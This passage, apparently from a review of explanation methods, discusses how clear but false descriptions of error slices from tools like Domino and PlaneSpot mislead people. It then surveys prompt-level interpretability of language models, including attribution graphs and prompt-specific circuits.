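For correctness, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe than random errors, but about half of the descriptions of PlaneSpot slices were wrong.

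### Clear descriptions of faults that do not exist

A serious objection to regional explanations is that a clear description may be convincing even if it is false, as the results for PlaneSpot illustrate. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images fitted a description and whether it was correct. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms.

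They suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses broccoli in 30% of the photographs that contain it, whether or not the broccoli is on a plate. If 200 photographs show broccoli on a plate, the model misses it in about 60 of them. An algorithm can easily fill a slice with 20 of these 60. Someone who sees those 20 photographs will naturally conclude that plates cause the errors, although the model does just as well with plates as without.

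The measurements were too rough to rule out a weak link between clarity and correctness. Johnson and colleagues tested each description on 15 to 40 images. For a true accuracy of 70%, samples of that size have a margin of error of 14 to 23 percentage points, which is large compared with the 20-point threshold, so some descriptions may be in the wrong category. But the result is a good reason not to treat a description's clarity as evidence that it is correct.

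People also described the same slice differently. Three people saw each slice, and all three agreed on its description in only 25% of cases and all three disagreed in 30%. A company that acts on the wrong description may waste effort or do harm. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, engineers collect more snowy photographs because they believe that a car's vision system misses stop signs in snow. If they are wrong, retraining on these photographs could make the system worse elsewhere.

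Defining a group by an exact rule prevents disagreement about which cases belong to it. The selection problem remains, because an algorithm that compares many rules will also favour groups where the model looks inaccurate only by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate everywhere, and an analyst checks 20 separate groups of 50 records. There is a 39% chance that the model's measured accuracy will be 80% or less in at least one group. If the analyst tests that group again on 50 new records, the chance of another result that low is only 2.5%.

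Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend testing every description on new data before acting on it. They also suggest that tools look for counter-evidence, such as images that fit the description but on which the model does well. Most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that gave the user the idea, which may strengthen a false belief. Several people could also describe the same slice independently and then discuss where they differ.

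A description of the model's behaviour can be tested even more directly by changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they removed the source tag from horse photographs and added it to a car. An engineer who suspects that a credit model ignores income for applicants under 25 can change those applicants' incomes and see whether the predictions change. This test does not require true outcomes, but the changed inputs must be realistic. It shows only what the model does, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether that is a fault, as the doctors did for asthma.

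The alternatives to regional explanations also mislead people. When participants looked at random errors, 65% of their testable descriptions were wrong, compared with 27% for Domino. In Chromik and colleagues' study, explanations of single predictions made participants overconfident. A named group at least gives people a claim specific enough to test. The risk of being misled is greatest when people skip the test because the description seems to make sense, or when a study counts reading the explanation correctly as success, as MUSE's user study did.

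### One prompt at a time in language models

The question of scope also arises for language models, although the methods there examine the model's internal workings instead of treating it as a black box. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at the next word for a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how they work. A simpler replacement model breaks the network's activity into many internal features, most of which are inactive at any moment. The graph links the words of the prompt to the active features, and those features to the possible next words, weighting each link by its contribution.

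*ADAG* (2026) uses a well-known example question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graphs show that models first retrieve the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. On its own, this local explanation does not show whether the model takes the same two steps for other cities or for a differently worded question.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in each graph by meaning, which people previously did by hand. On questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, and a second step flagged the interesting ones for people to read. This helps when there are too many explanations to inspect, but the method groups features within a prompt rather than the prompts themselves.

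*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a regional explanation. It traces a separate circuit, the set of components that produce an answer, for each prompt. The main task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuits form clear clusters that match prompt formats. In GPT-2, the clusters depend on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording. The same components receive different signals in different clusters, so the model identifies the right name in more than one way.

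As with "working days", a reader can identify a prompt's format from the prompt alone. But these models are small by current standards (the largest has about 2 billion parameters), and the sentences follow fixed templates. Ordinary text has no such list of formats, so it would be much harder to tell where one cluster ends and another begins. The signals were also harder to interpret in the largest model, where 31% had a short description that passed the team's test, compared with 63% in GPT-2.

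Other researchers look for what stays the same across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for 100 prompts per concept and finds that they share a core set of features but differ outside it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) rewords a single fact in several ways and combines each feature's scores across the versions. It discards any feature whose activity rises for some wordings and falls for others.

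Discarding these features removes noise, but it could also remove a real difference between groups of prompts. In the three-feature example, the same rule would discard *X*₁. A regional method would instead look for the condition that reverses its effect.
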